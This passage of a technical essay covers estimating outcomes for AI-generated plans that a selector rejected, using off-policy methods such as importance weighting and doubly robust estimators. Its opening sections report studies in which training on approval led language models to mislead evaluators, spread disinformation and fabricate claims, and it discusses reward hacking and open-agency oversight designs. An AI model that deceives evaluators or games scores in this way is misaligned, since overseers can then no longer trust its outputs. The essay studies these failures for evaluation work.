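# Scoring AI plans that were never carried out: logged decisions, simulators, natural experiments and expert hindsight

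## Why a rejected plan has no outcome to score

Counterfactual evaluation means estimating how a course of action would have turned out if someone had taken it. Doctors face this problem with drugs they did not prescribe, and lenders with applicants they refused. It also arises when several AI systems submit plans for the same job. Each system that submits a plan is a *proposer*, and the person, panel or system that decides which plan goes ahead is the *selector*. Only the selected plan runs and produces a result. The others are *rejected plans*, and nobody sees what they would have done. Any score for a rejected plan has to come from an *estimator*, a procedure that supplies a number in place of the missing result. The accuracy of these numbers matters a great deal once people use them to pick plans or train the proposers.

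### Proposers, selectors and executors

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, calls this division of labour an open agency, in contrast to the older picture of a single AI agent that forms goals, plans and acts by itself. In an open agency, generative models produce many plans on request, other models criticise them, people use that advice to choose a plan, and separate systems carry out bounded pieces of it on a budget and a schedule. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler points out that human institutions already run large projects this way, with planning teams, decision-makers, operational units and monitors who report back. Discarding plans is part of the safety case, because a bad plan does little harm if the selector spots it before anyone acts on it.

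In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a related but more formal design. It has separate stages for learning a model of the world and eliciting what people want, for planning with that model, and for acting in real time. He now says the draft has been largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British research agency ARIA. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that programme has since dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems and turned to a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance.

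Monitoring in such an arrangement covers the plan that ran. If five proposers compete, four of them get no feedback from the world.

### Why anyone would want the missing scores

The simplest method is to reward a proposer whenever the selector picks its plan. This rewards persuasive plans as well as good ones, because the selector may pick either. Several experiments suggest which kind training favors when approval is the only reward.

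*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the results of training language models on human feedback. Human approval of the models' answers rose by 6.0 to 9.4% on question answering and by 14.3% on programming, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators' error rate on programming tasks rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Training with a reward for correctness itself did improve correctness, so the problem was the original reward.

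In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the only reward was the change in a listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, one model went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

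None of these experiments involved a selector choosing among working plans, and an engineering panel is presumably harder to fool than a simulated shopper. But the panel's advantage depends on being able to check plans against their outcomes, and rejected plans have no outcomes.

One could reward a proposer according to the real result when its plan is carried out, and give it zero otherwise. This ties the reward to reality, but if the selector distrusts a proposer and rejects its plans, the proposer gets the same zero for a brilliant plan as for a ruinous one. Choosing one plan out of eight also gives the proposers at most three bits of feedback, however long the plans are. Accurate scores for all eight would give them far more.

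Scores for rejected plans are also needed to check the selector's decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a microlending company for which he once consulted. Human loan officers decided on applications, and the company recorded repayment for the loans they approved. When the AI system would have rejected a loan that the officers approved, he could test its decision against the repayment record. When it would have approved an applicant the officers rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The company's data could therefore reveal the officers' mistaken approvals but not their mistaken refusals.

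Retraining on the record does not fix this. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker that scores each case, accepts those above a threshold, and sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts. The naive solution is to learn from the accepted cases alone. If a selector wrongly scores all phased migrations below the threshold, it will reject them, retrain on the remaining cases, and never get an outcome that could correct the error.

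### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe this problem using *potential outcomes*. Let Y(a) be the result that would follow if plan a were run. Every candidate plan has such a value, whether or not anyone carries it out. If the selector chooses plan D, the record contains only Y = Y(D). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard name for this, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". With two plans per job, half of all potential outcomes are permanently missing, and with eight plans, seven-eighths are.

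Y(a) is a single number only if "plan a ran" means one definite thing. Liu and colleagues call this assumption consistency. They also assume no interference, meaning that what happens in one case does not depend on the plan chosen in another. Both assumptions can fail for AI plans. Executors improvise, so the plan on paper may differ from the plan that would have run, and two jobs may compete for the same staff or network.

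For example, an operator might have 1,000 server migrations to carry out, 800 routine and 200 hard. Two proposers, A and B, each submit a plan for every migration. The operator uses A's plan by default, but a lottery assigns B's plan to 10% of the routine migrations. The operator never uses B's plan for hard migrations.

| | Routine (800 cases) | Hard (200 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of A's plan | 720 | 200 |
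| Successes | 576 (80%) | 100 (50%) |
| Runs of B's plan | 80 | 0 |
| Successes | 72 (90%) | no record |
| B's true success rate | 90% | 30%, hidden from the operator |

A *policy* is a rule for choosing a plan in each situation, possibly with probabilities, and its *value* is the average result it would produce. "Always use A" has a value of 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74. "Always use B" has a value of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78. B is therefore the better proposer overall, but it is worse on hard migrations. The operator has never run B on a hard migration and so doesn't know either fact.

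### What the selector's habits do to the record

The table summarizes *logged decisions*, which are records of past situations, the plans chosen in them and the results. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the decisions of one policy to estimate the value of another. *Double Clipping* (2023) describes the usual form of a decision log. Each entry records the situation, the action, the reward and the *propensity*, which is the probability that the policy in use at the time would pick that action. B's propensity is 0.1 on routine migrations and 0 on hard ones.

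*Overlap* is the condition that every plan to be scored had some chance of being chosen in every kind of situation. "Always use B" violates it, because it would use B's plan in 200 cases where B had no chance of being chosen. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) uses a weaker, more practical version, which requires only that the old policy gave some chance to the plans the new policy would choose. Whether overlap holds then depends on the new policy as well as the log. The policy "B on routine migrations, A on hard ones" meets this condition, since the log contains real runs of every plan it would use. Its value is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, better than either proposer alone. The operator can therefore evaluate the best of the three policies, though not "always use B".

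B's value would be 0.72 if it failed on every hard migration and 0.92 if it succeeded on every one. Any value in between is consistent with the log (setting aside chance error in the 80 routine runs). A's 0.74 lies inside that range, so the log can't show which of the two is better. D'Amour explains a similar result for human decisions from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024). The data can only bound the performance of an AI system that has never made live decisions, and the bounds widen with the share of cases that the system would have accepted and people refused.

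Data has *selective labels* when it records outcomes only for the cases a decision-maker accepted. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. Its standard example is bail, where court records show whether defendants would come back only for those the judge released. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), diagnostic researchers in medicine were already studying this problem as "verification bias". This is the distortion that arises when only some patients get the definitive test. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formally defines the label as the true outcome if the decision was yes and as missing if it was no.

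Competing plans differ from bail because the record shows an outcome even when a plan is rejected. If the operator rejects B's plan, the migration still happens with A's plan. The case is then recorded as a success or a failure, with no blank entry to indicate that the result is A's and that B's plan was never carried out.

The example is also simpler than real life, because a lottery made the choice on routine migrations. A human selector may react to something that never enters the log, such as an overconfident tone in the plan or a rumour about the server. D'Amour calls such inputs "intangibles". If they are also related to success, the cases where the selector picked B differ from the others in ways the log doesn't record, and B's success rate in the log is no longer a reliable guide to its success rate elsewhere. The assumption that choices are as good as random once one has accounted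 for the recorded facts is called unconfoundedness. Liu and colleagues note that randomised trials satisfy it by design, while other data usually satisfy it only approximately.

### Two ways for an estimate to be wrong

The simplest estimate of the value of "always use B" is B's success rate in the log, 72 of 80, or 0.90. The true value is 0.78. If the operator repeated the whole year many times with fresh lotteries, the estimate would still average about 0.90. An estimator's *bias* is the average gap between its estimate and the true value. Here it is +0.12, and it comes entirely from the 200 hard cases that B was never used on.

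The estimates would also vary around their average. With 80 runs and a true success rate of 90%, the number of successes would usually fall between 67 and 77 by chance, giving estimates from about 0.84 to 0.96. The *variance* measures this spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Ten times as many migrations under the same rules would greatly reduce the variance but leave the bias unchanged, so a large log does not correct for a selector who always refuses the same kind of plan.

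Variance depends on how the selector spread its choices, as well as on how many it made. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommendation service with 10,000 items and tried to estimate the value of a policy that concentrates on the ten best. They needed 100,000 records when the old policy had spread its choices evenly over all the items, but only 1,000 for the same accuracy when it had concentrated on ten items that looked promising. For plans, this suggests that a log full of choices nobody would now consider helps little, even if it is large.

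### Ranking, valuing and rewarding

People ask three different things of an estimator, and a score that serves for one may fail at another.

An operator choosing between two plans needs to know only which ranks higher. An estimator that adds 0.10 to every score still puts B (0.88) ahead of A (0.84). The usual measure for this purpose is *rank correlation*, a number from −1 to 1 showing how well two orderings agree.

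Suppose the operator rejects any migration plan with a value below 0.75. The same estimator passes A, which should fail because its true value is 0.74. The operator needs accurate absolute values to decide whether to act at all, or whether a better plan is worth its extra price. Even small absolute errors can put plans in the wrong order, since an estimator that is never off by more than 0.03 can score A at 0.77 and B at 0.75, reversing their true order.

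An estimate used as a training reward must meet a stricter standard, because the plans change in response to it. Scores that were accurate for last year's plans must stay accurate for plans written to obtain high scores. Otherwise, training produces reward hacking, where plans score well without achieving the result the score stood for. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Narita, 2018) distinguishes evaluating a policy nobody has deployed from using the same logs to find a better one. The difference matters even when the proposer isn't trying to game the score. A simulation in *A Practical Guide of Off-Policy Evaluation for Bandit Problems* (2020) fitted a policy to a set of records and then scored it on those same records. The score could be seriously biased even though the simulation left no outcome hidden, and the bias shrank as the sample grew.

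### Where substitute scores come from

The operator can estimate a score for B's plan on a hard migration in several ways. One is to reuse logged decisions statistically, correcting for how the selector chose. A simulator can play the plan out, and where no engineer has written one, a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what happens after each action, may stand in. A language model can read the plan and predict the result. Occasionally chance or an arbitrary rule, rather than merit, decided which plans went ahead, which makes a *natural experiment*. Sometimes a plan that one selector rejected ran later under another. Experts can review the file and judge what they would have expected. Finally, the operator can carry out a small random sample of the rejected plans and use this *anchor sample* to check and correct every other estimate.

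## Estimators that reuse logged decisions

The operator in the migration example has a log of 1,000 decisions and wants to estimate the value of a policy that nobody has deployed. The two basic methods are to reweight the logged results so that their mix of plans matches the new policy's, or to fit a model to the logged results and predict the missing ones.

Let x be the situation, a the plan that ran and r its result. The selector's policy is π₀, so π₀(a|x) is the propensity of plan a in situation x, and π is the new policy. If q(x,a) is the average result of plan a in situation x, the new policy's value is

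V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a|x) q(x,a)

The operator knows π and can read the mix of situations, P(x), off the log, so only q is missing.

### Importance weighting

The policy "B on routine migrations, A on hard ones" has a true value of 0.82. The log contains 280 runs that match this policy's choices, made up of 80 runs of B with 72 successes and 200 runs of A with 100 successes. Their plain average is 172/280, or 0.61, which is far too low because hard migrations make up 71% of these runs but only 20% of the operator's jobs.

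*Importance weighting* fixes the mix by counting each result in proportion to how much likelier the new policy was to produce it than the old one:

estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)

B's propensity on routine migrations was 0.1, so each of its runs there gets a weight of 10, representing itself and nine similar migrations that the lottery assigned to A. A's runs on hard migrations get a weight of 1, and all other records get 0. The estimate is (72 × 10 + 100 × 1)/1,000 = 0.82, which is correct.

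In situation x, the selector chooses plan a with probability π₀(a|x), and the weighted result is then q(x,a) × π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) on average. Multiplying the two cancels π₀(a|x) and leaves π(a|x) q(x,a), which is that plan's share of V(π). Summing over plans and averaging over situations gives V(π), so the estimator is unbiased in general.

The cancellation needs correct propensities and unconfoundedness, meaning that q(x,a) is the same whether or not the selector chose a. The new policy must also be independent of the records used to score it, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) note in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. Finally, π₀(a|x) must be positive wherever π(a|x) is, because a zero propensity cannot be cancelled. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls this condition full support, and it is the practical version of overlap from the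 previous section.

"Always use B" lacks full support on hard migrations, so its estimated success rate is 72 × 10/1,000 = 0.72, below the true rate of 0.78. According to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), the expected reward on the unsupported actions determines this bias. Here, 20% of migrations are hard and B succeeds on 30% of those, so the estimate is too low by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

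The direction of this error depends on how the operator scores results. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the missing cases count as failures and B looks worse than it is. If a success scores 0 and a failure −1, the missing cases count as successes and B looks much better than it is. The 8 logged failures then give an estimate of −0.08, when B's true score is −0.22. So when an operator logs losses, importance weighting is likely to overrate plans that nobody tried in the cases with high losses.

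### Self-normalised weighting

Large weights also magnify the effect of chance. Suppose the lottery had picked B 90 times on routine migrations, with 81 successes. B's success rate would still be 90%, but importance weighting would count each success ten times and divide by the 800 routine cases, giving 810/800, or 101%, which is impossible.

The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the total weight instead of the number of cases:

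estimate = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the unlucky draw this gives 810/900, or 0.90 again. The method is justified because the weights average 1 when overlap holds, so their total should be close to n. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe the trade-off as lower variance in return for a small bias that vanishes as the log grows.

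The guarantee depends on that average of 1. For "always use B", the 80 runs have a total weight of 800 across 1,000 cases, an average of 0.8. Self-normalising gives 720/800 = 0.90, the same as B's plain success rate in the log, because dividing by 800 leaves out the hard migrations. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that this estimator stays biased however much data there is when the average weight is not 1. A policy can even raise its score by moving away from the logged data, which matters when someone optimises against the estimate.

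The average weight is worth checking first. An average of 0.8 means that a fifth of the new policy's choices have no counterpart in the log.

A second check, the *effective sample size*, measures how unequal the weights are. It is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². For "B on routine migrations, A on hard ones", this is 1,000²/8,200, so the 1,000 records give about as much information as 122 direct observations of the new policy. Li's *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) shows that, for a policy with one fixed choice per situation, the effective sample size depends on how often the selector chose the plan the policy would choose.

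Jeunen and Gupta recommend a different correction, which subtracts a constant β from every result and adds it back at the end:

estimate = β + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − β)

Any fixed β leaves the estimate unbiased under overlap, and β = Cov(w, wr)/Var(w) minimises its variance. Jeunen and Gupta prove that in large logs this choice does at least as well as self-normalising, which behaves like the same formula with β set to the policy's true value. They still regard self-normalising as a stable default for very small logs. Neither method adds information about hard migrations. For "always use B", the formula reduces to 0.72 + 0.2β, so β stands in for B's unknown success rate on the missing fifth.

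### Outcome models

The other approach is to predict the missing results. An *outcome model* q̂(x,a) is a function fitted to the logged results, and the *direct method* averages its predictions for the plans that the new policy would choose:

estimate = (1/n) Σ q̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))

The direct method, which uses a fitted model to predict each plan's result, needs no propensities. Its variance is usually low because it never multiplies a result by a large weight. Its bias is the model's average error on the plans the new policy picks, and the fitting process doesn't target those plans. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out that a model fitted without reference to the new policy may be accurate mainly in areas that don't matter for evaluating that policy.

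In the example, B beats A by 10 percentage points on routine migrations. A model that adds a plan effect to a difficulty effect applies the same 10-point advantage to hard cases and predicts 60% for B there. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84, which is 0.06 too high.

This model has three free parameters and the log has three observed success rates, so it fits the log perfectly whether or not its assumptions are right. Other models fit equally well. B fails half as often as A on routine migrations, and if that ratio held on hard ones, B would succeed on 75% of them and the estimate would be 0.87. If the ratio of B's success rate to A's (90 to 80) held instead, the estimate would be about 0.83. Held-out testing can't show which model is right, because the log contains only cases the selector allowed.

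Whether the model overestimates or underestimates depends on its form. Bastani and colleagues discuss two common sources of error: a model family that is too simple for the real process, and regularisation, which deliberately shrinks estimates to keep flexible models from fitting noise. Shrinkage pulls predictions towards zero where data are scarce, which for a rarely chosen plan is nearly everywhere. The errors become systematically optimistic when someone uses the same model to pick a policy and to score it. Bastani and colleagues show that this can happen even when the model is accurate on held-out data.

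### The doubly robust estimator

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the outcome model's prediction for each case and, wherever the log contains a real run of the plan, corrects the prediction by the weighted error:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [ q̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

Dudík and colleagues analyse the doubly robust estimator's bias when both the outcome model and the propensities are somewhat wrong. Let Δ = q̂ − q be the model's error, and let δ = 1 − p/p̂, where p is the true propensity and p̂ the one used in the formula. The expected value of one case's term is q̂ + (p/p̂)(q − q̂). Substituting q + Δ for q̂ gives q + Δδ, so the bias is the average of Δδ. The direct method's bias is the average of Δ, and importance weighting's is the average of −qδ.

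Suppose the outcome model overestimates a plan's true success rate of 0.90 by 0.10, and the operator uses a propensity of 0.10 when the true one was 0.08. Then δ = 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.2. Importance weighting is off by 0.18 and the direct method by 0.10, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.02. The doubly robust estimate has no bias if either the outcome model or the propensity is exactly right.

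The variance falls too, because the weights now multiply prediction errors instead of whole results. By Dudík and colleagues' formula, the variance per routine migration for B is about 8.2 with importance weighting and about 0.9 with the doubly robust estimator, if the outcome model is off by 0.05.

For "always use B", the doubly robust estimate is 0.84, no better than the direct method. On hard migrations p is zero, so δ is 1 whatever p̂ the operator enters, and the bias is Δ. The correction has no logged runs to use in the cases where the model is wrong. If the outcome model instead predicted 85% on routine migrations and 60% on hard ones, its direct estimate would be 0.80. The correction would add (72 − 68) × 10/1,000 = 0.04, fixing the routine cases but not the hard ones. The resulting estimate of 0.84 would be farther from the truth, because the model's errors on routine and hard migrations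 had partly cancelled.

The operator should fit the outcome model on different records from those used for the correction, or split the log into parts and rotate them between the two uses. A long list of possible plans still makes the weights large, and Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues note in *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) that doubly robust estimates can then be very noisy. They also report that no estimator is best on every task. Choosing the best one from the log is hard because measuring an estimator's error requires the true value that the operator is trying to find.

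### What the log allows without assumptions

Each of these estimates for B equals 0.72 + 0.2h, where h is the success rate the method in effect assigns to B on hard migrations.

| Method | Implied success rate of B on hard migrations | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0% | 0.72 | −0.06 |
| Outcome model (10-point advantage carries over) | 60% | 0.84 | +0.06 |
| Doubly robust, with the same model | 60% | 0.84 | +0.06 |
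| Plain average in the log | 90% | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 90% | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| Truth | 30% | 0.78 | |

The log is consistent with any h from 0 to 1, which gives the earlier interval from 0.72 to 0.92. In general, the width of such an interval is the share of the new policy's choices that lack overlap, times the range of possible results. If eight proposers each won an eighth of the jobs and the logged facts fully determined every choice, each proposer's interval would be 0.875 wide, which is almost useless.

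B beats A if 0.72 + 0.2h exceeds 0.74, so to choose B the operator has to believe that it would succeed on more than 10% of hard migrations. An engineer might vouch for that without being able to say whether the figure is 30% or 60%. The operator could also assume that hard migrations are never easier than routine ones for the same proposer, which caps h at 90% and the top of the interval at 0.90. Under that assumption, the self-normalised estimate is at the top of the interval. I think it is better to ask for h directly than to leave it implicit in the choice of estimator.

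### Plans with many steps

A migration usually takes a series of decisions, each of which depends on how the last one went. Importance weighting handles this by treating the whole run as a single action. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at its steps:

w = [π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/π₀(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H)/π₀(a_H|s_H)]

Here s is the state of the job at each step and H, the *horizon*, is the number of steps. The behaviour of the servers and the network cancels out of the ratio, so the operator needs no model of them.

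Suppose that at each of 20 steps the old policy chose evenly between two options, and the new policy always takes one particular option. Each matching step has a ratio of 2, so a fully matching run has a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. About one run in a million matches. A log of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is exactly zero. If one run matches and succeeds, the estimate is about 105, although a success rate can't exceed 1. The estimator is still unbiased, because its average over many logs approaches the true success rate, but an operator with only one log gets either zero or a number far above 1.

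*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gave this problem its name. Self-normalising often reduces the variance but does not stop it growing exponentially. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes a step-wise version that weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point. This helps when rewards arrive along the way, but not when a migration succeeds or fails only at the end.

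Jiang and Li also extend the doubly robust estimator to many steps by applying it backwards from the end of each run. With q̂ as the predicted total future reward, ρ as the ratio at a single step and V̂ as the average of q̂ over the new policy's choices, the estimate from step t onwards is

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t (r_t + V_{t+1} − q̂(s_t,a_t))

Good predictions remove much of the variance, but some of it cannot be removed. Jiang and Li prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the state is the entire history and no further structure is assumed. The bound multiplies the chance variation at each step by the average squared weight accumulated so far, which doubles at every step in the 20-step example. An operator who needs a usable estimate for a long plan must therefore accept some bias or assume some structure.

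*Fitted-Q evaluation*, which *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced, does both. It is an outcome model for multi-step decisions, and it learns from single steps instead of complete runs. Start with any guess Q₀ for the total future reward of taking action a in state s. For each logged step (s, a, r, s′), compute a target

y = r + γ Q_{k−1}(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards, equal to 1 if they count in full. Fit a regression that predicts y from s and a, call the result Q_k, and repeat. The estimate is the average of the final Q over starting states, using the new policy's first action.

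Suppose a migration is a data copy followed by a cutover, and the new policy copies live and rehearses the cutover. In the log, live copies end clean 70% of the time and leave mismatched records 30% of the time. Rehearsed cutovers succeed 95% of the time from a clean copy and 60% of the time from a mismatched one. Fitted-Q evaluation first estimates the two cutover success rates, then weights them by how often live copies end in each state. This gives the new policy an estimated success rate of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845, even if no logged run combined a live copy with a rehearsed cutover.

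That gain depends on the state including everything that affects later steps. If live copies leave open connections that the log doesn't record, a "clean" live copy differs from a "clean" offline copy and the combined figure is wrong. The regression must also be able to represent the true values, but that isn't enough to ensure accuracy. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) proves that, in reinforcement learning from fixed logs, errors can grow geometrically with the number of steps even when the model's features fit perfectly and the logged data cover them well. An error that grows by 20% at each backward pass is about 38 times as large after 20 passes. In such cases, reliable estimates require logged behaviour quite close to that of the policy being evaluated.

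Estimates can be too high or too low, but overestimation is the usual worry. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns of "wild extrapolation" from limited data and penalizes high value estimates for unfamiliar actions.

Liu, Tang and colleagues weight the states that a policy visits instead of whole runs. In their example, the states form a ring, and one policy mostly moves clockwise while the other moves anticlockwise just as often. Whole-run weights explode, but by symmetry both policies visit every state equally often, so the single-step ratio is a sufficient weight. In other cases, the operator has to estimate how much more often the new policy would visit each state, and the old policy must have visited every state that the new one would. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines those state weights with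 a value model, so that only one of the two has to be accurate. The approach suits systems that return to the same states repeatedly, such as a recommendation service, better than a one-off engineering project, which may never revisit a state.

### When the selector knew something the log omits

When the selector is a person rather than a lottery, the operator usually has to estimate propensities from how often the selector chose each plan in similar recorded situations. This fails if there is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the selector's choice and the result.

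*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) gives a two-action example that is easy to adapt to server migrations. Suppose half of all servers have an undocumented dependency. A bold plan always works on servers without one and always fails on servers with one, while a cautious plan works 70% of the time on both. The selector hears about dependencies from the servers' owners and picks the better plan 90% of the time, but the log doesn't record the dependencies or what the owners said.

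The bold plan would succeed 50% of the time if it were used everywhere. In the log it succeeds 90% of the time, because the selector mostly kept it away from the servers where it fails. The selector chose each plan in half of the cases, so the estimated propensity is 0.5 and every run of the bold plan gets a weight of 2. Importance weighting therefore also gives 90%. It correctly gives 70% for the cautious plan, so the operator picks the bold plan, which is 20 percentage points worse.

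None of the usual checks reveals this bias. The estimated propensities match the observed frequencies because the operator computed them from those frequencies, and the average weight is exactly 1. Jeunen and London prove that it equals 1 in expectation for any new policy. In their simulation with two million records, the estimates still favored the worse action until the selector's choices were close to random. The bias depends on the selector's true propensities, which can't be recovered from the log. Doubly robust estimation doesn't help, because its reward model and its propensities omit the same fact.

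A skilled selector makes plans look better in the log than they would be in general use, because the selector picks each plan for the cases that suit it. If the selector turns to a proposer only in desperate cases, that proposer looks worse than it is.

If the recorded facts fully determine which plan a person chooses, each situation has only one possible plan and overlap fails. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats this as the extreme case of missing support. If people choose differently in cases that look identical in the log, something unrecorded caused the variation and may well have affected the result. Only variation from a source unrelated to the result, such as a lottery, gives both overlap and trustworthy propensities.

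### Plans that nobody has submitted before

The example has also treated "B's plan" as one recurring action, although B writes a different text for every migration. If each text counts as a separate action, the text the new policy would submit appears nowhere in the log. Every weight is then zero, so the importance-weighted estimate is zero and the self-normalised estimate is undefined, because it divides zero by zero.

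If language models write the plans, the operator could in principle weight each logged text by the ratio of the probabilities that the new and old models assign to it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) writes out this ratio for agents that act through text but doesn't use it, for two reasons. The logged runs may come from a mixture of models, prompts and versions, so the old probabilities are unknown and generally intractable. The weights also grow exponentially with the length of the run.

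Even with exact probabilities, the horizon problem also occurs within each plan, because a model writes text in small pieces called tokens. If a new model gives each token of a 500-token plan a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the plan's weight is about 40 billion, and if each probability is 5% lower, the weight is below one in a hundred billion.

Recommendation researchers face a milder form of this problem with ranked lists. Ordering ten items out of a hundred allows about 6 × 10¹⁹ lists, so treating each list as a single action is impractical. Jeunen and Gupta discuss a common solution, which assumes that the reward at each position doesn't depend on the other items in the list. A similar assumption for plans would mean scoring the backup step, the copy and the cutover separately. That assumption is much harder to defend, because a fast cutover is safe only if the backup works.

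The operator has to decide which differences between texts to ignore. One option, as in the example, is to treat the proposer's identity as the action. The propensity is then the chance that the selector picks B's submission, whatever it contains. This works for B as it was when the log was made, but stops working when someone retrains B.

Another option is to describe each plan by a few features, such as whether it is phased and whether it includes a rollback rehearsal, and to weight by how often each policy produces those features. The 2026 work on deterministic logging describes earlier methods that use *embeddings*, numerical summaries of actions, this way to keep weights from becoming too large. For the estimate to be unbiased, the features must capture everything about a plan that affects its result. With only the two features above, two phased plans with rehearsed rollbacks count as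 the same plan, even if one names the wrong database.

These methods estimate the average value of a policy, but an operator who wants to reward proposers needs a score for each plan. Importance weighting supplies one. A plan scores r/p if the selector chose it and zero otherwise, where r is the observed result and p is the plan's propensity, the probability that the selector would choose it. The average score is p × Y/p, which is the plan's true result Y. If the selector distrusts a proposer and chooses its plans only one time in ten, each success is rewarded ten times as much, so the distrust no longer lowers the proposer's average reward. However, the scores are very noisy, and a plan with no chance of selection still scores zero.

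The doubly robust estimator gives smoother scores. If a plan didn't run, the correction term is zero and its score is just the outcome model's prediction, however much the logged data contribute to the average.

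## How logged-data estimates compared with real results

The migration operator could check the estimate for "always use B" only by running B on hard migrations. Researchers can test the same methods where the true answer is available, by using a randomised trial as the benchmark, generating outcomes from a known formula, or running the new policy after estimating its value. They have done this for budget allocation, medical treatment and LLM agents, and the estimates get less accurate in roughly that order.

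### Many similar decisions

Logged-data estimates are easiest to make when a selector has made many similar decisions and its probabilities are on record. In August 2026, Li tested this situation with policies that rank cases by expected benefit and treat as many of the top ones as a budget allows. Such a policy would suit an operator with the budget to use B's plan on only a fifth of migrations. Two of the five datasets had exact answers because their outcomes came from known formulas. The other three were randomised trials, two of them in marketing. Li turned each trial into a decision log by discarding records so that the rest resembled the choices of a selector with known probabilities, and kept the real outcomes of those that remained.

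The errors were usually small. On the two datasets with exact answers, the median error was about 3% of the policy's true value for both the direct method and the doubly robust estimator, 4% for self-normalised weighting and 6% for importance weighting.

Errors of this size can still hide the difference between policies. Li repeated the test on 11,400 pairs of twins, treating each pair as one case with both outcomes recorded. Importance weighting's error was only 1.6% of the policy's value but 62% of the spread between achievable policies. This also made it hard to pick the best policy. When Li scored three candidates on one shared log, the direct method and importance weighting found the best one 57 to 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With six or seven candidates, they found it 32 to 34% of the time, compared with about 15% for guessing.

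These results assume that the operator knows the selector's probabilities, or propensities. When they were known, importance weighting was more than 10% off in 6.3% of the settings. When Li estimated them from the log instead, that share rose to between 37 and 63%, depending on the model. The doubly robust estimator's typical error stayed near 4%, because its outcome model compensated for the bad propensities. A bad outcome model also affected it less than the direct method. On one dataset, a cruder model raised the direct method's error from 3.6% to 9.9% and the doubly robust estimator's from 3.7% to 4.9%. However, Li's artificial selector used only recorded facts, so the test had no hidden confounder, a problem that doubly robust estimation can't fix.

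The effective sample size was a useful warning only when the propensities were accurate. With known propensities, it was lower in a failing setting than in a sound one about 85% of the time. When Li used the selector's overall treatment rate as the propensity for every case, that figure fell to 5%, so the check was misleading almost every time. Most operators have only a single log, and there the effective sample size was little help in comparing candidates, even with known propensities. Its median correlation with the error was −0.11.

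A trial is also an imperfect benchmark. Li computed the "true" value first from the same people used for the estimates, and then from a separate third of the trial. On all three trials, the best method was a weighting or doubly robust method when the people were the same, but the direct method when they were separate. Using separate people also made every method's error 48 to 114% larger. The benchmark's chance error was much larger than the differences between the methods.

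### Medical records and randomised trials

In most real logs, a person made the choices for reasons that may not have been recorded. Medicine has the most evidence on how much this matters, because researchers often analyse insurance or hospital records on questions that a randomised trial has also answered. A careful version of this is *target trial emulation*, in which researchers write down the trial's protocol, including who qualifies, which treatments to compare and when follow-up starts, and then apply it to the records.

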